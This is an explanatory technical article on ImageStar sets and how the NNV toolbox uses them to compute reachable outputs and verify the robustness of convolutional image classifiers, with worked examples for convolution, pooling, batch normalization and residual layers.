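# ImageStar sets for computing the reachable outputs of convolutional neural networks

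## The problem: every output a convolutional network can give on a set of images

An ImageStar describes an infinite set of images with a finite amount of data: one fixed image, a list of other images that can be added to it in varying amounts, and linear constraints on those amounts. ImageStars are used in formal verification, which proves properties of programs rather than testing them. A verification tool passes an ImageStar through an image classifier, much as it would a single image, to get a description of every output the classifier can give on the set. If the correct label scores highest in all of those outputs, the classifier labels every image in the set correctly.

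Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageStars in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* and built them into NNV (Neural Network Verification), an open-source MATLAB toolbox. An ImageStar extends the star set, a similar description for plain vectors that earlier work had applied to simpler networks. The toolbox's latest version still includes ImageStars, alongside newer related sets for video and graphs, as Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report in *NNV3*.

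### A classifier as a chain of layers

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which take an image as an array of numbers with a height, a width and a number of channels. A greyscale image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is a 28 × 28 array with one channel, so it has 784 pixel values. A colour image has three channels, for red, green and blue. Each layer turns the array into another array, often of a different size, and passes it to the next layer. Six kinds of layer matter here.

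- A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights (a kernel) across the array, and at each position multiplies the weights with the values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant.
- A batch normalization layer shifts and rescales each channel by numbers that stay fixed once training is over.
- An average pooling layer replaces each small window of values with their mean.
- A max pooling layer replaces each small window of values with the largest of them.
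- A ReLU layer (for "rectified linear unit") keeps every positive value and turns every negative one into zero.
- A fully connected layer strings all the values into one long vector and computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of the whole vector plus a constant.

The last fully connected layer outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax never changes which class ranks highest, so Tran and colleagues leave it out of the analysis and work with the scores.

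### Local robustness, and why tests cannot establish it

Small changes to an image, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can flip a classifier's label. A classifier is locally robust on a stated set of images around a given image if it gives the same label to every one of them. The most common choice of set allows each pixel value to move by at most some amount ε. Write x₀ for the original image, y for its correct label and fᵢ(x) for the score of class i on image x. Local robustness then means:

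for every x whose pixel values all lie within ε of those of x₀, and every class i other than y, f_y(x) − fᵢ(x) > 0.

Other sets are often more realistic, such as all images made by darkening only the brightest pixels of a given image. An ImageStar can describe any bounded set of images defined by linear constraints, which includes both cases. An image in the set that the network mislabels is a counterexample.

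Trying images from the set and checking their labels cannot cover every case, because each trial settles only one image and the set has infinitely many. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, grants that the count is finite on a computer, which stores numbers in finitely many bits, but there are still too many images to test. If each of the 784 pixel values in an MNIST digit can either stay the same or move by a single step, there are already 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 237 digits.

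Adversarial attacks use a network's gradients to search for counterexamples. They succeed far more often than random trials, but a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with counterexamples that attacks miss. They chose particular images near an original and trained each network to misclassify those images while resisting attacks everywhere else. They also limited how badly each network misclassified the chosen images, because a large error made them easier for attacks to find. They then ran a stronger attack and discarded every planted counterexample it found, which left 206 across 26 networks. Because these networks are artificial, they are little evidence of how often attacks miss counterexamples in ordinary classifiers.

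### The reachable set

The alternative is to compute with the whole set at once. Tran and colleagues define the reachable set of a network layer by layer. Let the network consist of layers L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ, and let I be the set of input images. Then

R₁ = { L₁(x) : x in I },

R₂ = { L₂(z) : z in R₁ },

and so on up to Rₙ = { Lₙ(z) : z in Rₙ₋₁ }, which is the reachable set of the network: all the outputs it can produce on I, and nothing else. Going one layer at a time loses nothing, because the possible inputs of each layer are exactly the possible outputs of the one before. It also shrinks the problem a good deal. Nobody needs a theory of whole networks, only a rule for each kind of layer that turns a set of inputs into the set of outputs.

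A tiny network from Albarghouthi's book shows the idea. It takes one number x, computes 2x + 1, and applies ReLU. If x ranges from −1 to 1, the first layer outputs every number between −1 and 3, and ReLU maps these to every number between 0 and 3. This short calculation proves that the output never exceeds 3 for any of these infinitely many inputs. For a classifier, the last step is to check that label y has the highest score at every point of Rₙ.

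The set of outputs of a convolutional layer is harder to handle than an interval on a line, because it lies in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions and can have a complicated shape. Most of the difficulty is in finding a description of the set that a computer can store and pass through the next layer.

### What "robust", "not robust" and "unknown" mean

An exact analysis computes the reachable set itself. An over-approximation contains the reachable set and possibly some outputs that never occur. The computed set must not leave out any reachable output, because that output might be a misclassification.

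The extra outputs can prevent the analysis from proving that a robust network is robust. Suppose a network has two classes with scores x and x − 0.5, where x ranges from 0 to 1. The first class always wins by 0.5, so the network is robust. If the analysis keeps only a separate range for each score, 0 to 1 for the first and −0.5 to 0.5 for the second, it loses the link between the scores. The ranges then allow the pair (0, 0.5), in which the second class wins. No input produces that pair, but the analysis cannot rule it out from the ranges alone, so it cannot prove that the first class always wins.

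Verification researchers describe methods as sound or complete. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a method as sound if its proofs are valid and its counterexamples are real, and as complete if it always produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time.

Exact analysis is both sound and complete. If it returns "robust", every possible output has the right label. If it returns "not robust", some output in the computed set has the wrong label, and since the set contains only real outputs, some image in the input set must produce it. The ImageStar method can also construct the set of all such images. Exact analysis never returns "unknown", provided that the computer does not run out of time or memory.

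Over-approximation is sound but incomplete. A "robust" result is still correct, because if every point of the larger set has the right label, so does every point of the reachable set inside it. But if the larger set contains a point with the wrong label, that point may not be reachable, so the result is "unknown". Proving "not robust" then requires an actual image that the network mislabels. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe how the toolbox looks for one by running sample inputs from the set through the network, returning "unsafe" if one of them violates the property and "unknown" otherwise. The toolbox's current manual, VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods*, gives the reverse order for competitions, where NNV samples first and computes sets only if sampling finds no violation.

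*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that complete methods often cannot settle hard cases within a reasonable computing budget, despite years of speed-ups. The yearly competition for verification tools therefore sets a time limit on every problem. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong result, which cancels the points from fifteen correct ones.

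A verifier that is sound on paper can still be wrong in practice, for two reasons. First, programs have bugs. Zhou and colleagues used their planted counterexamples to catch false proofs of robustness from three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Second, many verification algorithms assume real numbers with unlimited precision, while an actual network uses rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues point out that an image very close to the boundary between two results may fall on either side, depending on the software that runs the network. A proof of robustness usually applies to the idealised network, and the deployed one could still differ where the winning score leads by a very small margin.

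### Linear programs

The ImageStar method relies throughout on solving linear programs (LPs). An LP is the problem of finding the smallest or largest value of a linear expression whose variables must satisfy linear constraints.

Suppose two pixel values in an image can increase, the first by s and the second by t, where 0 ≤ t ≤ s ≤ 1. Suppose also that the correct label's score exceeds the next-highest score by 3 + 2s − 4t. The allowed pairs (s, t) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A linear expression on a triangle always reaches its minimum at a corner. The margin at these corners is 3, 5 and 1, so the correct label always scores at least 1 higher than the other label.

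Without the constraint t ≤ s, the permitted pairs fill a square whose fourth corner, (0, 1), gives a lead of −1, and the proof fails. The same loss occurred in the example with the two separate score ranges, and it is the reason to keep constraints rather than ranges alone.

A related question is whether any pair satisfies all the constraints. If we also require the lead to be zero or less, no pair in the triangle above does. Albarghouthi explains the simplex algorithm, the classic method for LPs, as a way to answer this question, and solves a two-variable example in two steps. Real problems have far more variables and too many corners to list, but solvers handle them well. Each LP takes little computation, but this method takes a lot because it has to solve a great many of them.

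### Affine layers and piecewise linear layers

The six kinds of layer fall into two groups, and nearly everything in the method follows from which group a layer is in.

Convolution, batch normalization, average pooling and fully connected layers are affine, meaning each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Fully connected layers are affine by definition. Average pooling over a 2 × 2 window gives each of the four values a weight of ¼. Batch normalization, once training has fixed its numbers, multiplies each value by one constant and adds another. Convolution can be written as a matrix, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016) show in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. A 3 × 3 kernel on a 4 × 4 array becomes a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns, where each row holds the nine kernel weights and seven zeros.

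Max pooling and ReLU layers are only piecewise linear. Their inputs divide into regions, and the layer applies a different affine formula in each one. ReLU has two formulas for each value, since it either keeps the value or sets it to zero. Max pooling over a 2 × 2 window has four, one for each position that might hold the largest value.

An affine layer maps a line segment to a line segment or a point. It also maps any set that an ImageStar can describe to another such set, so a single ImageStar describes the layer's outputs on that set exactly.

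ReLU can bend a straight segment. For example, the pairs (x + 1, x) for x from −1 to 1 form a segment from (0, −1) to (2, 1). ReLU leaves the first number unchanged, since it is never negative, and replaces the second with zero whenever x is negative. The result is a bent line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 1). The point halfway between its two ends, (1, 0.5), is not on the line. An ImageStar with linear constraints always contains the point halfway between any two of its members, so no single ImageStar can equal this set. Two ImageStars can represent it exactly, one for each straight piece. A single ImageStar can instead cover the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), which contains the bent line but also points that no input reaches.

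Wherever a max pooling or ReLU layer bends the set, exact analysis splits it into pieces, while over-approximation encloses it in a single larger set. Splitting can double the number of sets at each ReLU value, so 30 such values could in the worst case produce over a billion sets. This growth probably cannot be avoided entirely, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, as Albarghouthi notes, so every known complete method can take exponentially long on some networks. Over-approximation avoids the growth, but every later layer must also process the extra points, which may cause the analysis to return "unknown".

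## How an ImageStar describes a set of images

An ImageStar has a fixed image, called the anchor image, and a set of generator images that can be added to it in varying amounts.

### The definition

Tran and colleagues write an ImageStar as a triple ⟨c, V, P⟩.

- c is the anchor image, an array with height h, width w and nc channels.
- V = {v₁, …, vₘ} is a list of m generator images, each with the same shape as the anchor.
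- P is the predicate, a condition on the m predicate variables α₁, …, αₘ. It consists of p linear constraints, written together as Cα ≤ d, where C is a matrix with p rows and m columns and d is a column of p numbers.

The set of images is then

{ c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d }.

If no values of the variables satisfy all the constraints, the set is empty, and a solver can check this with one LP.

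NNV stores the anchor and the generators in one four-dimensional array of shape h × w × nc × (m + 1), called the basis array. The fourth index selects an image: 1 for the anchor, 2 for the first generator, and so on. Fixing the other three indices gives the m + 1 numbers that describe one pixel value. The first is the pixel's value in the anchor, and each of the others is how much that value changes when the corresponding variable increases by 1.

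### A 4 × 4 example

The example below is a 4 × 4 grey image in which a single pixel value can change. It follows an example in Tran and colleagues' paper, and later sections reuse it.

```
anchor c          generator v

0  4  1  2        0  1  0  0
2  3  2  3        0  0  0  0
1  3  1  2        0  0  0  0
2  1  3  2        0  0  0  0
```

The predicate is −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. In the form Cα ≤ d this is two constraints, α ≤ 2 and −α ≤ 2, so C is the column (1, −1) and d is the column (2, 2).

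The value in row 1, column 2 is 4 + α, which can be anything from 2 to 6. The other fifteen values are fixed. The set therefore contains infinitely many images, which form a line segment if we treat each image as a point in sixteen-dimensional space. The basis array stores the list (4, 1) for the value in row 1, column 2, and the list (3, 0) for the value just below it.

The same set has many other descriptions. For example, we could put a 0 in row 1, column 2 of the anchor and let α run from 2 to 6. The anchor would then lie outside the set, since no image in the set has a 0 there. NNV's documentation calls the anchor the "center", but by definition it need not be in the middle of the set, or even in the set.

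### Encoding changes to an image

If k pixel values can change independently, the ImageStar needs k generators, each equal to 1 at one of those positions and 0 everywhere else. When every value can move by up to ε, each variable satisfies −ε ≤ αᵢ ≤ ε and there is one generator per pixel value, which means 784 for an MNIST digit and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. According to VeriVITAL's *Set Representations*, NNV users can create such a set by supplying the image and two arrays, which give the largest decrease and the largest increase at each position.

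The bounds can differ from one value to the next, which helps near the ends of the scale. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.005. A value of 0.003 could then drop to −0.002, which no real image contains. If the network mislabelled only such images, the analysis would wrongly return "not robust". The code in VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, an example for a network that labels each pixel separately, prevents this by clipping the ranges at 0 and 1 before it creates the ImageStar. The variable for the value 0.003 then runs from −0.003 to 0.005.

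Tran and colleagues tested their MNIST classifiers with a brightening attack, though their version darkens pixels. Pixel values range from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The attack replaces each value x at or above some threshold with any number from 0 to δx, where δ is a small fraction. With δ = 0.01, a white value of 255 ends up between 0 and 2.55, so the brightest parts of the digit turn almost black.

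Each attacked value has its own generator. With the original image as the anchor, the variable for a value x ranges from −x to −(1 − δ)x, so δ controls how far the darkened value can vary. This range excludes zero, so the original image is not in the set. The threshold controls the number of generators. On average over 100 test images, 15 values reach a threshold of 250, 21 reach 245 and 25 reach 240.

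For a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Tran and colleagues used a version of the attack that does brighten the image. Values in these images run from 0 to 1, and the attack can raise any value x of at least 1 − δ to any number up to 1, so the variable for that value runs from 0 to 1 − x. Here δ only determines which values the attack can change, so a larger δ adds generators without altering the ranges of the existing variables.

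A single generator can also change many pixel values at once. A generator filled with ones raises or lowers the brightness of the whole image. Using the image itself as the generator multiplies every value by the same factor.

Tran and colleagues used this for VGG16 and VGG19, two large classifiers of photographs. They first ran DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change that flips the label, and subtracted the original photograph from the altered one. The difference between the two is the only generator:

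{ original + α × difference : l ≤ α ≤ l + δₘₐₓ }.

This formula gives the original photograph at α = 0 and the altered one at α = 1, so the set is a short segment of the straight line between them. With l = 0.98, the segment starts 98% of the way to the successful attack. One generator is enough for an image of any size because all the pixel values change together in fixed proportions.

These segments are extremely short because the tests used a δₘₐₓ of 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷. Even a pixel value that the attack changed from 0 to 255 would vary by at most 0.000051 within the set. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so after rounding, all the images in a segment would usually be identical. A proof of robustness on such a segment is therefore much weaker than a proof for a set in which pixel values change independently by visible amounts.

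### What linear constraints add to separate bounds

If the only constraints are a lower and an upper bound on each variable, the ImageStar is a zonotope, a simpler kind of set that verifiers such as DeepZ use. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. Zonotopes are usually defined with each variable ranging from −1 to 1, and any other bounds can be converted to this form by shifting the anchor and rescaling the generators.

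Constraints that link several variables allow other shapes. Take the 4 × 4 example, but add a second generator equal to 1 in row 2, column 2. Then replace the old bounds with

α₁ ≥ 0, α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1.

The two pixel values can now increase by at most 1 in total. The allowed pairs (α₁, α₂) form a triangle, which is not a zonotope because it has no centre of symmetry. Separate bounds of 0 to 1 would give a square with twice the area. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. If ten pixel values share a total increase of at most 1, the allowed region fills 1/3,628,800 of the box given by separate bounds.

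We can also keep only the images in a set that satisfy a linear condition, by writing the condition in terms of the predicate variables and adding it to the predicate. The anchor and the generators don't change. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give this rule for ordinary star sets in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, and it works the same way for images. In the original one-generator example, suppose we want only the images whose top row sums to at most 8. The sum is 0 + (4 + α) + 1 + 2 = 7 + α, so the new constraint is α ≤ 1. The exact treatment of max pooling and ReLU layers depends on adding constraints in this way.

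An ImageStar with enough generators can represent any bounded set of images defined by linear constraints on the pixel values. The simplest way is to use an anchor of zeros and one generator per pixel value, so that each variable equals one pixel value. The predicate is then the same constraints that define the set.

### What an ImageStar cannot describe exactly

The allowed values of the variables form a polytope, a shape with finitely many flat faces. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a star set is the image of a bounded polytope under a linear map. An ImageStar therefore has only flat faces and is convex, meaning it has no dents.

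This rules out the Euclidean ball, a common choice of set in robustness research, which contains all images whose squared pixel changes add up to at most r². That constraint is quadratic, so no finite list of linear constraints can match it exactly. An ImageStar can only enclose the ball, so the input set already contains extra images, and these may prevent a proof.

The loss is small with two pixel values, where the ball is a disc. A square around the disc has 27% more area, and a regular octagon has only 5.5% more. With the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit, the corners of the enclosing box are 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball is. Extra constraints can cut off those corners, but the number needed for a close fit grows exponentially with the number of pixel values.

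A single ImageStar also cannot represent the set of images in which either of two pixel values changes, but not both. The set contains an image in which only the first value has increased by 1 and another in which only the second has. An ImageStar that contains both must also contain the image halfway between them, in which both values have increased by 0.5, but that image is not in the set. Two ImageStars, one for each value, can describe the set exactly. Covering changes to any one value of an MNIST digit this way takes 784 ImageStars, and covering changes to any two takes 306,936.

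Finally, an ImageStar cannot restrict pixel values to whole numbers. If it contains images with the values 2 and 3 at some position, it also contains images with every value in between. For a classifier that only receives whole-number images, a proof of robustness still holds, since it covers all of those images and more. A counterexample with fractional values may not apply, because rounding them might restore the correct label.

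### Images or vectors

An ordinary star set has the same definition, except that the anchor and generators are vectors. Researchers first used star sets to verify large systems governed by linear equations. An ImageStar becomes a star set if we write each image's values in a single column. The 4 × 4 example becomes a vector of sixteen numbers plus α times another vector of sixteen numbers. The predicate does not change, and the two sets contain the same information.

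The layout of the image makes no difference for some tasks. Zubair and colleagues note that the column form is convenient for finding the smallest and largest value at each position, and a fully connected layer needs a column.

The layout matters for convolution and pooling, which combine neighbouring values. VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar* gives efficient convolution as the main reason for keeping the image layout. If the anchor and generators are still images, NNV can run ordinary convolution code on each of them. Flattening them into columns would require multiplying each column by a matrix. For a layer that uses 3 × 3 kernels to turn a 224 × 224 colour image into 64 channels of the same height and width, the kernels contain 1,728 weights in total, while the matrix has about 483 billion entries. Each row of the matrix has at most 27 nonzero entries.

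A program could store only the nonzero entries of the matrix, but it would still have to keep track of which entries of the column were neighbours in the image. Keeping the images as arrays avoids this and lets NNV use existing convolution libraries.

### The range of a pixel value

Max pooling and ReLU layers need to know how small and how large each pixel value can get. Let c₀ be the anchor's value at some position, and let g₁, …, gₘ be the generators' values there. The pixel value is

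c₀ + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ,

which is a linear expression in the variables. Its exact range takes two LPs, one to minimise the expression subject to Cα ≤ d and one to maximise it.

There is also a quick estimate that needs only the bounds of each variable. If αᵢ lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, the term αᵢgᵢ cannot be smaller than the lesser of aᵢgᵢ and bᵢgᵢ, or larger than the greater of them. Adding up these limits gives

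lower estimate = c₀ + min(a₁g₁, b₁g₁) + … + min(aₘgₘ, bₘgₘ),

upper estimate = c₀ + max(a₁g₁, b₁g₁) + … + max(aₘgₘ, bₘgₘ).

Taking both the minimum and the maximum accounts for negative generator entries, where a larger αᵢ gives a smaller pixel value. Zubair and colleagues use the same sums to enclose a star set in a box.

The estimated range always contains the true one, but it can be too wide because it ignores constraints that link the variables. In the triangle example, suppose a convolutional layer adds the values in row 1, column 2 and row 2, column 2. The result is (4 + α₁) + (3 + α₂) = 7 + α₁ + α₂. Since α₁ + α₂ is at most 1, two LPs give the exact range of 7 to 8. The estimate allows both variables to be 1 at once, so it gives 7 to 9.

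If the predicate only bounds each variable separately, the estimate is exact, because all the variables can reach their worst values together. This holds for sets of changed images such as the brightening attacks and DeepFool segments described earlier. LPs become useful only after a max pooling or ReLU layer has added constraints that link variables.

In NNV, `getRanges` computes the bounds with LPs, while `estimateRanges` estimates them faster but less precisely. NNV starts with the estimate and solves LPs only where the estimate is inconclusive, because Tran and colleagues aim to solve as few LPs as possible in each layer.

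### How much memory an ImageStar takes

The basis array contains

height × width × channels × (m + 1)

numbers. The predicate adds p × (m + 1) more for C and d. Separate lower and upper bounds make p equal to 2m, so the addition is small for sets with few generators. When every value is free to change, C and d written out in full contain twice as many numbers as the basis array, although nearly all of them are zeros. The table gives the size of the basis array for some of the sets above.

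| Set of images | Image shape | Generators | Numbers in the basis array |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 × 4 example | 4 × 4 × 1 | 1 | 32 |
| MNIST digit, brightening attack on 15 values | 28 × 28 × 1 | 15 | 12,544 |
| MNIST digit, every value free to change | 28 × 28 × 1 | 784 | 615,440 |
| Photograph, DeepFool segment | 224 × 224 × 3 | 1 | 301,056 |
| Photograph, every value free to change | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 22,658,829,312 |

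At eight bytes per number, the basis array of the last set alone takes about 169 GB before the network processes anything. The computer that Tran and colleagues used in 2020 had 63 GB of memory. The DeepFool segment for a photograph of the same size takes less than 3 MB, which helps explain why they could analyse VGG networks.

The array can also grow inside the network, because early layers often output many more channels than they receive and an over-approximation adds generators. Tran and colleagues give the example of an array of shape 224 × 224 × 64 with 100 generators, which could arise after the first ReLU layer of VGG19. It contains about 324 million numbers and takes about 2.4 GB of memory.

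When the values in an image can change independently, each generator has only one nonzero value, so most of the numbers in the input set are zeros. Tran, Choi and colleagues save memory in *StarV* by leaving out the zeros, but their format flattens the images, so it needs an extra step to recover which values were neighbours.

### The same form for videos and network weights

In NNV3, Tumlin and colleagues treat ImageStars as one case of a general template, which consists of an anchor, generators and linear constraints on the generators' coefficients. The anchor and generators can be arrays of any fixed shape. A VolumeStar uses four-dimensional arrays for medical scans or for videos, with a video's frames along the fourth dimension. On a classifier of four-frame videos of MNIST digits, VolumeStars proved robustness for seven of ten videos at each of three sizes of change, up to 3/255 per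 value, and the other three results were "unknown". A ModelStar describes uncertainty in a network's weights, which rounding or faulty hardware can cause. For example, if a layer computes 2x + 1, the input x is exactly 3, and the weight 2 may be off by up to 0.1, then the output is 7 + 3α with −0.1 ≤ α ≤ 0.1, which is again an anchor plus a multiple of a generator. Zubair and colleagues prove that a ModelStar is exact for any number of independent errors in the weights of one convolutional or fully connected layer, as long as the layer's input is fixed. If the input varies too, the output contains products of two variables, so a set with linear constraints generally has to over-approximate it. In a test on 100 MNIST images, Tumlin and colleagues let every weight in one layer vary by about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. ModelStar proved that the label stayed correct for 69 images, compared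 with 13 for an earlier method.

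## Convolution, batch normalization and average pooling: the layers computed exactly

The affine layers (convolution, batch normalization, average pooling and fully connected) have the form f(x) = Ax + b, where x is the image written as a column of numbers, A is a matrix of weights and b is a column of constants called the bias. A short calculation shows why such a layer maps an ImageStar exactly to another ImageStar, and gives the new anchor and generators.

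### The affine rule

Every image in an ImageStar is the anchor plus multiples of the generators. Multiplying such an image by A and adding b gives

f(c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ) = Ac + b + α₁Av₁ + … + αₘAvₘ = f(c) + α₁Av₁ + … + αₘAvₘ.

The new anchor is f(c), the new generators are Av₁, …, Avₘ, and the predicate stays the same.

This ImageStar contains every output, because each input image has coefficients that satisfy the predicate, and its output has the same coefficients. It contains nothing else, because any coefficients that satisfy the predicate define an input image, and f maps that image to the output with the same coefficients.

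The bias is added only to the anchor. If f(x) = 2x + 1 and x = 3 + α, the correct result is 7 + 2α. Adding the bias to the generator as well would give 7 + 3α, which is 10 at α = 1, but f(4) = 9. The code in NNV's developer guide *Adding New Set Types* multiplies the anchor and all the generators by the weights, adds the bias to the anchor, and copies C and d unchanged.

In *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Differing Layers*, Masara (2023) gives the example of a 5 × 4 rectangle that is rotated by 45 degrees and shifted. The centre and the two generators change, the four constraints stay the same, and the star set describes the tilted rectangle exactly. Inequalities on the coordinates could also describe it exactly, but Masara notes that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for applying affine maps to sets in that form.

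### Convolution

For a convolutional layer, Tran and colleagues run the ordinary convolution on the anchor and the same convolution with zero bias on each generator. Three settings determine which pixel values each kernel reads:

- The stride S is the distance between neighbouring windows.
- The padding Z is the number of rows and columns of zeros that the layer adds on each side of the image.
- The dilation D is the spacing between the values that the kernel reads within a window.

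For a kernel K with bias b, the output at row i and column j is

y(i, j) = b + Σ K(p, q, k) · x(S(i − 1) + D(p − 1) + 1 − Z, S(j − 1) + D(q − 1) + 1 − Z, k),

where the sum runs over the kernel's rows p, columns q and channels k, and any x outside the image counts as zero. The settings are fixed before the network sees an image, so y is always a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, and the affine rule applies.

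The earlier 4 × 4 example has the value 4 + α in row 1, column 2, where −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. Tran and colleagues convolve it with a 2 × 2 kernel, using a bias of −1, a stride of 2, no padding and a dilation of 1 (no gaps between kernel entries).

```
kernel       new anchor     new generator

 1  1        1   0          1  0
-1  0        1  -1          0  0
```

In the top left window, the anchor gives 0 + 4 − 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. The generator's only nonzero entry is multiplied by a weight of 1, so the generator's output there is 1. The layer's output set therefore has the rows (1 + α, 0) and (1, −1), still with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2.

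Changing the settings changes where α appears:

- With a stride of 1, the output is 3 × 3 and the changed pixel value falls in two windows. Both outputs equal 1 + α, so the ImageStar records that they are always the same.
- With a stride of 2 and one row or column of zeros on each side, the changed value falls under the kernel's weight of −1. The output in the middle of the top row is then −5 − α. The generator gets zeros around it too. If a layer padded with some other constant, the constant would go around the anchor only, because it does not vary with α.
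- With a dilation of 2, a stride of 1 and no padding, the kernel reads the corners of a 3 × 3 square. The output rows are (−1, 2 + α) and (1, 4).

### Average pooling and fully connected layers

Average pooling has no bias, so it acts on the anchor and the generators in the same way. On the original 4 × 4 set, 2 × 2 average pooling with stride 2 gives the rows (2.25 + 0.25α, 2) and (1.75, 2). The changed value can vary by 4, so the average that includes it can vary by 1.

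We apply a fully connected layer with weight matrix W and bias b by first flattening the anchor and generators into column vectors c̄ and v̄ᵢ. The new anchor is Wc̄ + b, and each new generator is Wv̄ᵢ. The flattening must follow the same order as the network's, or the weights will multiply the wrong values.

Suppose a fully connected layer with two classes follows the convolution above. Read row by row, the convolution's output is the column (1 + α, 0, 1, −1). Let the first class have weights (1, 1, 2, 0) and bias 1, and the second have weights (−1, 0, 1, −1) and bias 0. The scores are then

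first class: (1 + α) + 0 + 2 + 1 = 4 + α,

second class: −(1 + α) + 0 + 1 + 1 = 1 − α.

The first class leads by 3 + 2α, which is negative when α is below −1.5. Since α still has its original meaning, we can identify the images that the network assigns to the second class without searching for counterexamples. They are the images whose value in row 1, column 2 is below 2.5.

### Batch normalization

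A batch normalization layer treats each channel separately. Let μ and σ² be the channel's mean and variance, γ its scale, τ its shift, and κ a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer replaces each value x in the channel with

y = γ(x − μ) / √(σ² + κ) + τ.

With r = γ / √(σ² + κ), this simplifies to y = rx + τ − rμ, so the channel's new anchor is rc + τ − rμ and its new generators are rvᵢ.

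With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 2 (the whole square root in the formula), a scale of 3 and a shift of 1, r = 1.5 and batch normalization computes y = 1.5x − 2. The first value of the convolution's output, 1 + α, becomes 1.5α − 0.5. The whole output has the rows (1.5α − 0.5, −2) and (−0.5, −3.5).

A verifier can also merge the batch normalization layer with the convolution before it, by multiplying the kernel by r and replacing the bias b with rb + τ − rμ. In the example, the merged convolution has kernel rows (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, 0) and a bias of −3.5, and it gives the same output in one step. According to NNV's *Supported Architectures & Layers*, the tool handles batch normalization this way after both convolutional and fully connected layers.

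Batch normalization is affine only at inference, when the mean and variance are fixed. During training, the layer computes both from the current batch of images, so changing a pixel value also changes the numbers used to rescale it. For example, if a batch contains just two values, x and 0, their mean is x/2 and their standard deviation is |x|/2. Leaving out κ, the normalized x is then 1 for every positive x and −1 for every negative x, which is impossible for an affine function. Layer normalization, which is common in transformers, computes its mean and variance from each input even at inference, so the affine rule does not cover it.

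### Why the calculation is cheap

A program needs only the products Avᵢ, not the matrix A used in the proof. It can compute them by running the layer on each vᵢ with zero bias. If the software cannot switch off the bias, the program can also run the layer on an image of zeros, which gives f(0) = b, and compute Avᵢ = f(vᵢ) − f(0).

Applying the layer to an ImageStar with m generators therefore takes about as much computation as m + 1 ordinary evaluations. The convolution described earlier, from a 224 × 224 colour image to 64 channels, is the first layer of a VGG network. Each of its 3.2 million outputs takes 27 multiplications, or about 87 million in total. Multiplying by the full matrix would take more than 5,500 times as many. With 100 generators, the layer processes 101 images, which takes about 8.8 billion multiplications, still far fewer than one product with the full matrix.

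Neural network libraries suit this work because they routinely process many images at once. Tran and colleagues used the convolution and average pooling functions of MatConvNet, a MATLAB library. According to its developers' description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the verifier nnenum applies the ImageStar method to every linear layer supported by ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running trained networks.

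Some other methods do convert the layers. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) flattens the images and turns each convolutional and pooling layer into an equivalent fully connected layer. This lets a method designed for fully connected networks handle convolutional ones, but it requires the large, mostly zero matrices that ImageStars avoid.

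Affine layers also require no LPs, and their arithmetic does not depend on the number of constraints in the predicate. In the VGG19 test by Tran and colleagues, max pooling and ReLU layers took most of the time, while convolutional and fully connected layers took little.

The amount of computation grows with the number of generators. If every value of an MNIST digit can change, each affine layer processes 785 images, and over-approximating earlier max pooling or ReLU layers adds more images. Exact analysis also repeats the work for every ImageStar that earlier case splits produced. In StarV, Tran and colleagues run convolution and average pooling directly on their sparse format.

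The same rule works for VolumeStars. Tumlin and colleagues also use it for graph networks, which update each node's features by combining them with those of its neighbours. When that combination is affine, the result is exact for the same reason as in a convolution.

### Residual connections

Many image classifiers also have residual connections, which carry an array past one or more layers and add it to those layers' output. Masara explains that they help train very deep networks, whose performance can otherwise get worse as layers are added. If the bypassed layers output values near zero, the sum is almost the same as the original array.

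Suppose the bypassed layers together compute g(x) = Bx + e. For an input from the ImageStar ⟨c, V, P⟩, the sum of the two branches is

x + g(x) = c + g(c) + α₁(v₁ + Bv₁) + … + αₘ(vₘ + Bvₘ).

The program adds the two anchors, adds the generators that belong to the same variable, and keeps the predicate. The result is exact because both branches use the same α for the same image.

Treating the branches as independent sets loses that link. Take a value 4 + α, again with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2, and let the bypassed layers multiply it by −0.5. The true sum is

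(4 + α) + (−2 − 0.5α) = 2 + 0.5α,

which ranges from 1 to 3. If the second branch gets its own variable α′ with the same bounds, the sum becomes 2 + α − 0.5α′, which ranges from −1 to 5. The value 5 would require the input to be 6 in one branch and 2 in the other, which is impossible for a single image. The larger set is still a valid over-approximation, but it is three times as wide as the true one and has twice as many generators.

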